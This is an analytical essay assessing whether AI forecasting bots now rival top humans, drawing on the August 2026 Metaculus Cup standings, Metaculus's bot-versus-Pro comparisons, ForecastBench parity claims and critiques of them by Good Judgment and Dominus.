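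| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

AI systems held five of the top ten places. Three are in this table, so the other two placed between sixth and tenth, along with three people.

A single question could have overturned a lead of 40 points. If benshindel had kept a forecast of 75% on an event that happened, while laertes had kept one at 50%, benshindel would have moved ahead. Entrants can also move a long way during a season. In the first Quarterly Cup of 2025, the Metaculus bot that finished 25th had at one point ranked 277th or lower. In August 2026 there was less time for such a large move, because the fall season was due to open eight days later, but many questions with a deadline at the end of August had probably not been scored yet.

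In July, Astral Codex Ten compared the top of the early summer standings with the final top ten of the spring Cup and found only four entrants in both: the humans benshindel and MarcosO, and the bots laertes and manticAI. Preseen's AI had come third in spring, but in July its bot Preseen-Chestnut was 40th. De Neufville mentions the third place but not where Preseen stood in August.

Around the same time, Preseen's bot did better in Market Pulse, Metaculus's tournament on financial questions. It came first, ahead of every human entrant, including MarcosO.

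### How people described the result

In July, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that a bot would win at least one Cup before 2030. Ten Cups, including the summer one, were due to finish by then. If bots had an independent 15% chance in each, the chance of at least one win would be about 80%, so the 95% implies that forecasters expected bots to improve. The August table doesn't prove the 15% wrong, because events with a 15% chance do happen and laertes may not have kept its lead.

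De Neufville was fairly cautious for someone who works with a bot maker. He called the recent tournament placings "exhibition results" and wrote that they don't establish that AI forecasters are as good as human ones. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, which he still thinks was probably true at the time. By August 2026, he thought AI forecasters were close to human ones. He cited the Cup, the ForecastBench results and the ability of language models to solve important open problems in mathematics.

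Metaculus promoted a bolder view on 10 August, when it posted two quotations from an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. De Neufville reproduces both. In one, the host Kevin Roose said that "in some cases" AI systems now predict the future better than humans. In the other, Preseen's co-founder Veselovsky called the Cup a "World Cup of Forecasting" and said that some of the world's best forecasters compete in it. That can be true even though most entrants are amateurs, and a bot near the top has to beat only a few very good people to win. Metaculus and Preseen both benefit from this description, because a high place is more impressive against a strong field.

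The company was more restrained in its analysis of the separate summer tournament for bots. Besides reporting the Pro Forecasters' very slight lead as a team, Wilson ranked the ten Pros and all the bots individually. Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring. Bots took the other four, compared with five of the top ten in the August table of the Cup. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because the Pros are a selected group and answered different questions, but people and bots were mixed near the top of both.

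The leading human entrants' views are known mostly at second hand. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots, but did not name them or say whether they were playing in the Cup. The post said people were "still holding out" and compared benshindel and MarcosO to John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who narrowly beat a steam drill and then died. About six weeks later, laertes was ahead of both men.

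Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, became more confident during the year that bots had caught up. In July, he thought the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, though he guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else. In November, he cited the Cup as evidence that bots had caught up and linked to an article that *The Economist* published on 16 September, apparently under a headline about AI beating "some of the best human forecasters". The headline's claim is narrower than Alexander's, and it would have been true of the August table even with benshindel ahead of laertes, because the three bots in the top five were ahead of all but two people.

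### The best bot in each season

In early 2025, the best bot in the Cup was one of Metaculus's own simple bots. The table lists each season's best bot beside the best-known Metac bot.

| Season | Best bot | Place | Entrants | Metac bot's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | metac-o1 | 25th | 617 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th | About 550 | 37th |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th (unconfirmed) | 539 | 23rd |
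| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd | 1,130 | 33rd |
| Summer 2026, on 20 August | laertes | 1st (unfinished) | Unknown | Unknown |

The first of these, metac-o1, used OpenAI's o1 model, news from AskNews and Metaculus's standard template. Metaculus ranked it in the top 5% of a 42-question Cup, but warned that this did not necessarily make it a better forecaster than 95% of the participants.

Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025, the first time a bot had placed in the top ten. Toby Shevlane, the company's chief executive, called the result "kind of mind blowing". When the season opened in June, the forecasters had predicted that the best bot would score 40% of the top human performers' average, but Mantic scored over 80%.

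In August 2026, the two people in the first five places averaged 604.1 points, and laertes had 109% of that by the same measure. Comparing laertes with more people would make its lead look bigger, because those added would have lower scores. The third, fourth and fifth best humans each had fewer points than manticAI's 533.0, so laertes had more than 117% of the average of the top five humans. In about a year, the best bot went from a little over four-fifths of the top humans' average score to more than 100% of it, although the August 2026 table was unfinished.

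These are different bots, however, and the best one is known only after scoring. The more bots enter, the better the luckiest is likely to do. If each bot had an independent 10% chance of reaching the top ten, at least one of two bots would get there 19% of the time, and at least one of ten bots 65% of the time. Metaculus ran two bots in the first Cup of 2025, and companies have since entered their own.

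The number of bots in the top ten depends less on a single lucky entrant. No bots made the top ten in the first quarter of 2025, and one did that summer. The spring 2026 top ten had at least three (Preseen's, manticAI and laertes), and the table of 20 August had five. More entries would raise this number too, but five bots would be unlikely to reach the top ten of a large field unless several of them were good.

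### The gap between Metac bots and specialised bots

The Metac bots didn't climb in the same way. The best-known one placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that fall and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. That moved it from the top 7% of entrants to the top 5% and then the top 3%, but the spring field had many more occasional entrants, which made a high percentile easier to reach.

Mantic finished 29 places above the Metac bot in summer 2025, and Preseen finished 30 places above it in spring 2026. The obvious explanation is that the companies' extra research, repeated forecasts and corrections raise scores a lot. In the fall 2025 tournament for bots, the best scaffolds added an estimated 5 to 11 points a question, which would come to 250 to 550 points over fifty questions. On 20 August, laertes had 660.6 points, so a bot that far behind would have had between 111 and 411. This calculation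 is rough because the bot tournament scores each forecast at a single moment, while the Cup averages over time.

But the companies may also have had better models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the same prompt on many models in its tournament for bots. It reported that the best of these bots used GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting and came 18th overall. Nine of the ten highest-placed makers in Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4, so they had a newer model as well as their own scaffolds. The Metac bot in the Cup used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was not the model that had done best with Metaculus's prompt.

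A bot can fall many places if it keeps using an old model. As a fixed point of comparison, Metaculus kept one bot on GPT-4o through its first three tournaments for bots, with only small changes to the prompt. The bot came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth and 44th out of 45 in the first quarter of 2025. It fell mostly because its competitors improved, partly by moving to newer models.

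The effect of scaffolding is easier to isolate with another entrant in that last tournament, a hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot. It used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, yet came 8th, 36 places above Metaculus's bot with GPT-4o. Because the models were nearly the same, most of the difference probably came from twsummerbot's prompts, tools and other scaffolding. But this is only one pair of bots, and Metaculus chose it after seeing the results, so scaffolding is likely to help less in most cases.

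The bot metac-o1 won the same tournament with the plain template. Mantic placed third, the best of the outside competitors, using OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini for its final forecasts. Most makers had avoided o1 because of its price. A simple bot with a better model could therefore beat a company's system. In the next quarter, a Metac bot with o3 came second. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. By spring 2026, its best bot had fallen to 18th. That fits the survey finding that scaffolds matter more once everyone has a leading model, but newer models in the competing bots could explain some of the fall.

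Mantic's scaffold and model are hard to separate. The company told Metaculus in 2025 that it planned to replace o3-mini with its own models, and that its system had access to outside forecasts, news and economic data. If its Cup bot had the same access, some of its lead over the Metac bot may have come from other people's forecasts. More frequent updates could also have contributed.

Comparing a Metac bot with the best specialised bot, chosen after the season, is also a problem. Preseen came third in spring and looked far better than Metaculus's bot, but in July Preseen-Chestnut's 40th place was lower than any of the three final places in the Metac series. A company's average result over several seasons would be a fairer comparison than its best one, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. That would require entering two bots with the same model and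 update schedule, only one of them with the scaffold.

Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the best specialised bots, so he expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. In July, he had used a gap of nine months, based on Metaculus's estimate. Extending the trend for simple bots to that month and adding nine months of progress gave a score of about 31 for the best specialised bots, compared with 36 for the Pro Forecasters. At the usual rate of improvement, 0.9 points a month, the specialised bots would need about another six months to catch up.

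Several people in the field told him that nine months was too low, which would put the specialised bots closer to the Pros but leave ordinary models further behind them. The fall Cup could be a small test of his forecast for ordinary models. If Metaculus enters a bot with a current model and its usual prompt, and ordinary models have caught up, that bot should finish well above the spring's 33rd place.

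## Whether the ranking shows that AI forecasts better than people

laertes's lead in the Cup on 20 August depended on how well it judged probabilities, but also on luck, how many questions it answered, how often it updated its forecasts and which people had chosen to enter. To judge AI's skill from the ranking, we need to estimate how large those other effects are. Two contests outside the Cup help with this, because their organisers controlled for several of them.

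### How much of the lead could be luck

The results of one of these contests can be used to estimate the luck in a season of the Cup. Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of Pro Forecasters on 99 questions in spring 2026, and Wilson reported the results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The bots averaged 1.25 fewer points per question than the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, which is roughly the range of true average differences that would fit the data.

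The width of that interval depends on how much the gap varied from question to question, so we can calculate that variation from the width. Half the width is 3.62 points, which for 99 questions equals 1.98 standard errors. A standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts an average, and here it is 1.82 points. Multiplying it by √99 shows that the gap typically varied by about 18 points between questions.

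Good and bad luck partly cancel over many questions, so luck's effect on a total score grows only with the square root of the number of questions. Over sixty questions, luck would typically shift the gap between two entrants by 18 × √60, or about 140 points. Over the Cup's roughly fifty questions, the shift would be nearly 130 points.

Laertes finished 40 points ahead of benshindel. Two equally good entrants who both answered fifty questions would finish at least that far apart in about three seasons out of four. Laertes and benshindel were the top two of a long list rather than a pair chosen in advance. Among twenty equally good entrants whose scores varied this much by luck, the winner would finish about 42 points ahead of the runner-up on average.

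This estimate is rough. The spring test scored forecasts at a single moment and compared teams of ten, whose combined forecasts should vary less than those of one bot or one person. In the Cup, the zeros after an early resolution reduce the effect of luck as well as the points. Metaculus hadn't scored every question by 20 August, and if it had scored thirty questions, the figure would be about 100 instead of 130. On the other hand, the two spring teams were unusually close to each other. The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives 42 points a question, or nearly 300 over a season. A lead of 40 points is small by any of these estimates.

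A 40-point lead over fifty questions is 0.8 points per question. If laertes really were better by that much, it would take nearly 2,000 questions to distinguish the lead from luck at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about forty seasons, or thirteen years of Cups.

Astral Codex Ten argued in July that people and AIs were in a statistical tie, because every forecasting contest involves "a heavy dose of luck". Luck can hide a real difference in either direction, so the result doesn't show that they forecast equally well.

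Results from several seasons are better evidence of skill than results from one. Four of the spring top ten, two people and two bots, were also in the top ten early in the summer season. If the 54 entrants who answered most of the spring questions had all returned and been equally good, we would expect about two to make the top ten both times by chance, and there would be about a 7% chance of four or more. So skill probably matters in the Cup, and laertes, one of the four, probably has some skill.

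### How many serious competitors a bot has to beat

In spring 2026, the best-known Metac bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. Metaculus also ranked it among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and there too it was 33rd. All 32 entrants ahead of it were therefore regulars, and it beat only 21 of the others. The pattern was the same for a different Metac bot in the two 2025 seasons:

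| Season | Metac bot's place | All entrants | Regular entrants | Regulars behind the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 | 51 | 14 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd | 539 | 42 | 19 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 | 54 | 21 |

Among the regulars, these bots finished in the lower half each time, by a wide margin in summer 2025 and narrowly in fall 2025. Most of the entrants they beat had skipped many questions.

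The same correction hardly affects laertes, because a forecaster ahead of everyone is also ahead of the regulars. The significance of that lead depends on how good the fifty or so regulars are. Some are clearly excellent, but nobody selected them, and it is unknown how many Pro Forecasters or superforecasters played in summer 2026.

Missed questions could also explain the order at the top. De Neufville's table gives only total scores. If laertes had answered 50 questions and benshindel 46, for example, benshindel would have averaged 13.5 points a question and laertes 13.2. A program that answers every question can outrank a slightly better forecaster who misses a few.

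Ranking by average would cause a different problem. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 shared spring questions on which Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually. Its average of 23.16 points would have put it fifth, but its total put it 15th. The confidence interval for its average ran from 11 to 35 points, so it might have been better than every Pro or worse than all of them.

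### Updating, copying and having many bots

A forecaster who lowers a probability each week as the deadline approaches can gain seven or eight points on a single question over one who never does. Laertes and benshindel were separated by only 0.8 points per question, so laertes could have led despite slightly worse judgement by updating forecasts more often.

Whether that counts as better forecasting depends on what one wants to know. People who check a forecast on a random day want it to be current and accurate, whether the accuracy comes from insight or from scheduled updates. But testing whether a bot's analysis of Ethiopian politics is as good as an expert's requires comparing forecasts they made at the same time, with the same news available.

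Copying makes the ranking harder to interpret. Once the Community Prediction appears, a bot can start from the combined judgement of a hundred people and adjust it, as human competitors can too. If such a bot then outscores each of those people, the result shows that a program with access to a crowd's forecast can beat an individual, which is a weaker finding than that AI forecasts better than people.

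People can also use AI to forecast. In an experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. A bot that matches the top people in the Cup may therefore be matching people who use AI, which is more impressive than matching people without it.

The number of bots matters too, as Metaculus warned after its first comparison with the Pros in 2024. If luck shifts each entrant's total by about 90 points, as a typical gap of 130 between two entrants implies, the best of five equally good bots would finish about 107 points above its true level on average, and the best of thirty about 188 points above.

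But luck also helps the top person, who is selected from many entrants. If the regular entrants included forty people and ten bots of equal skill, the top person would on average have had more luck than the top bot. This selection effect makes any winner look more skilled than it is, but doesn't by itself explain why the winner would be a bot.

### Ten bots against ten Pro Forecasters

Metaculus's tournament for bots includes a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Each week in spring 2026, Metaculus also gave ten Pro Forecasters a random selection of the upcoming bot questions. The Pros had three days to answer each question, and the bots had only the last hour and a half. Neither group could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when each question closed.

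To guard against luck, it also chose the bot team by ranking the bots on 198 other questions, which the Pros never saw, and taking the top ten. A bot that made the team by luck was no more likely than any other to be lucky on the 99 shared questions.

Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median on yes-or-no questions and an average of the curves on numeric ones. To compare individuals, it used the spot peer score, which is a peer score taken at one moment instead of averaged over time. To compare the teams, it used the head-to-head score, which is a spot peer score with only two sides:

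Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for it)

Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or +41.

The series now covers six seasons. The first five rows come from the spring report and the last from Wilson's summer report:

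| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the p-value) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. For example, if the Pros gave it 60%, the bots would have given it about 49%. A score of −1.25 means that the bots gave it almost 99% of the Pros' probability.

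The Pros' early lead was too large to be luck in three of the first four seasons. Metaculus points out that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout, which fits all four intervals, even though their scores seem to get worse over that time. Some of the bots' weakness in 2024 was visible before the outcomes were known. In sets of questions where the chances of two events should have added up to the chance of a third, the Pros' sum was 2% too high and the bot team's was 24% too high, according to Metaculus.

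The gain of nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The small gain from spring to summer 2026 could easily be luck, because a difference at least that large would appear about 78% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.784).

The summer gap between bots and Pros was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, so the test found almost no evidence of a difference. But the estimated interval includes a lead of five points for either side. Combining the spring and summer results gives a rough estimate of a one-point lead per question for the Pros, with an interval running from a four-point Pro lead to a two-point bot lead. The Pros no longer have a large lead as a team, but it is still unclear whether they have a small one.

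The averages also don't show how often each team won or by how much. In spring, the Pro team did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a count this lopsided would have come up less than 1% of the time. But it doesn't prove that the Pros were more accurate, because a slightly overconfident team can win most questions and gain nothing overall. In the example above, the Pros at 80% win whenever the event happens and lose three times as much when it doesn't.

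In spring, the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric questions. A year earlier, they had been far behind on all three types. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, so the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, a bot's rank in the Cup would depend partly on how many numeric questions Metaculus asked.

### Why the Pros still took the top four places

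In summer 2026, the two teams were almost tied, but four Pros beat every individual bot. If the ten Pros and the ten best bots had been equally good, and their luck had been independent, there would have been only about a 4% chance that the top four were all Pros.

Part of the explanation may be that the Pros worked together. In the spring tournament, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments. Each Pro's forecast could already include the best ideas of the other nine, so combining the ten forecasts might add little. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could remove more of their errors. In spring, the bot team did better against the Pros than the best bot did alone.

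If this is right, the individual table compares single bots with members of a discussion group, which makes the Pros look better than they are. The 4% figure would also be too low, because people who share ideas tend to be right or wrong together. But some Pros may be better than any current bot, and the team result can't rule that out, because a median of ten forecasts doesn't show how good the best forecaster was.

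The spring results, from a few months earlier, also include the three bots that were in the Cup's top five in August. Laertes did well enough on the 198 bot-only questions to get into the bot team. On the 99 shared questions, Metaculus ranked cassi 14th and manticAI 19th among all the Pros and bots, and laertes wasn't in the top 20. The lowest of the ten Pros was 12th, so every Pro finished ahead of all three bots.

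The bots may have improved between the two contests. In the Cup, they could also update their forecasts and see the crowd's, and they competed against a field that nobody had selected. Luck could move any bot many places in the rankings of either contest.

None of this contradicts the August table. If the best people are one point per question better than the best bots, as the rough estimate from spring and summer suggests, they would gain 50 points over fifty questions, while luck shifts the gap by about 130. A top bot would then finish ahead of an equally diligent top human in about a third of seasons, and with several strong bots competing, at least one would do so more often. Bots took four of the top ten places against ten Pros in summer, so five of the top ten in an open contest is about what one would expect.

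### ForecastBench's comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench produced a similar result by a different method. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, gives AI systems yes-or-no questions and compares their accuracy with that of the median forecast from a group of superforecasters. About half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices or conflict statistics. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus.

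In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to show that the superforecasters were better. The superforecasters were still at the top of the overall table the institute posted with the announcement.

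AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Those questions suit a program because they mostly require looking up data and calculating base rates. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers the July result more significant because market questions often need judgement about events that have no close precedent.

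Earlier claims of parity mostly came from tests on questions whose answers were already known. Metaculus distrusted such tests because the answers can leak to the model. In one of them, by Phan and colleagues, a model had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against the human crowd's 0.0952. But only the model's score included a correction for calibration. Without it, the model's score was 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's. ForecastBench avoids the leak by using questions about future events.

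The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the questions the newer systems answered, and that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It wrote that the results fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI beating them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

### Good Judgment's objections

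Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in July with *Not So Fast*, which objects most strongly to how the human forecasts were made. The superforecasters made them in July 2024, largely alone, and updated them little. They usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the company cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals.

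This is a fair objection to the word "superforecaster" in the headline. ForecastBench measured what superforecasters can do in one sitting, and their best work is probably better. But the comparison also helps the humans because, as a reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute complained, it sets a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

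Metaculus's test addresses much of Good Judgment's complaint. Its Pros make new forecasts each season, on the same questions as the bots, and have three days to discuss and revise them. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus as a better example, because its Pros had led every time "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by July, but the spring results, published in September, were nearly level, with a margin of 1.25 points. Good Judgment also noted that the test's questions are all short-term.

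Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A sports database and a climate record settle those, so Good Judgment considers them to be really dataset questions. Its clients ask about new risks for which there is little data. The Cup has the same limitation, though its questions on elections and diplomacy are closer to what those clients ask about.

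Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, they kept their forecast for a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%.

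That test is weak evidence about forecasting in general. The bank makes about eight such decisions a year, and the test began with November 2024, so it can't have covered many more than a dozen. On the Cup's scale, a forecaster who gives the correct outcome 100% scores only 10.5 points more than one who gives it 90%, while the penalty for giving 100% to a wrong outcome is unlimited. One correct forecast at 100% doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

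### Market prices on ForecastBench

The remaining objection is that a model could get a good score by copying market prices, with almost no forecasting of its own. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment noted that in an earlier round, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

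In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much the prices matter by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the market, each covering at least 50 resolved market questions. 442 sets were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because a few of 527 will look impressive by luck.

Always answering 50% scores 50 on the benchmark's index, and submitting the market price shown would score about 70.9. On market questions, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The institute's own simple models typically scored 51.5 when they didn't see the price and 68.1 when they did, which is still less than they would have scored by copying it.

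Most of a typical system's score on these questions comes from market prices, but Cassi's score was higher than copying those prices alone would give. The superforecasters also had the prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi's system scored slightly higher than they did. The difference is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

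Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market when tested individually. Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked first on largely the same questions.

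The analysis also partly addresses the objection that the human forecasts are old. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, all from 2024, while some AI systems answered thousands of later ones. If it had been unusually easy to beat the market on the 2024 questions, the comparison would have favoured the superforecasters. When Dominus adjusted for the mix of questions, their score barely changed.

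Comparing scores from different dates is riskier. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their two-year-old forecasts had not changed. The institute's scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. Anyone who compared an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have wrongly concluded that the superforecasters were still ahead.

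The institute answered some of Dominus's questions about the scoring, explaining that it judges these systems against the market price on the day forecasts are due because they have tools and could look that price up. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed every effect in the analysis, and objects mainly to how other people repeat the results. The proposed remedy is to mark on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the market price.

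Metaculus could do something similar in the Cup with the Community Prediction, whose score it already tracks for the side contest. A bot's margin over the crowd would be a better measure of what it added than its rank.
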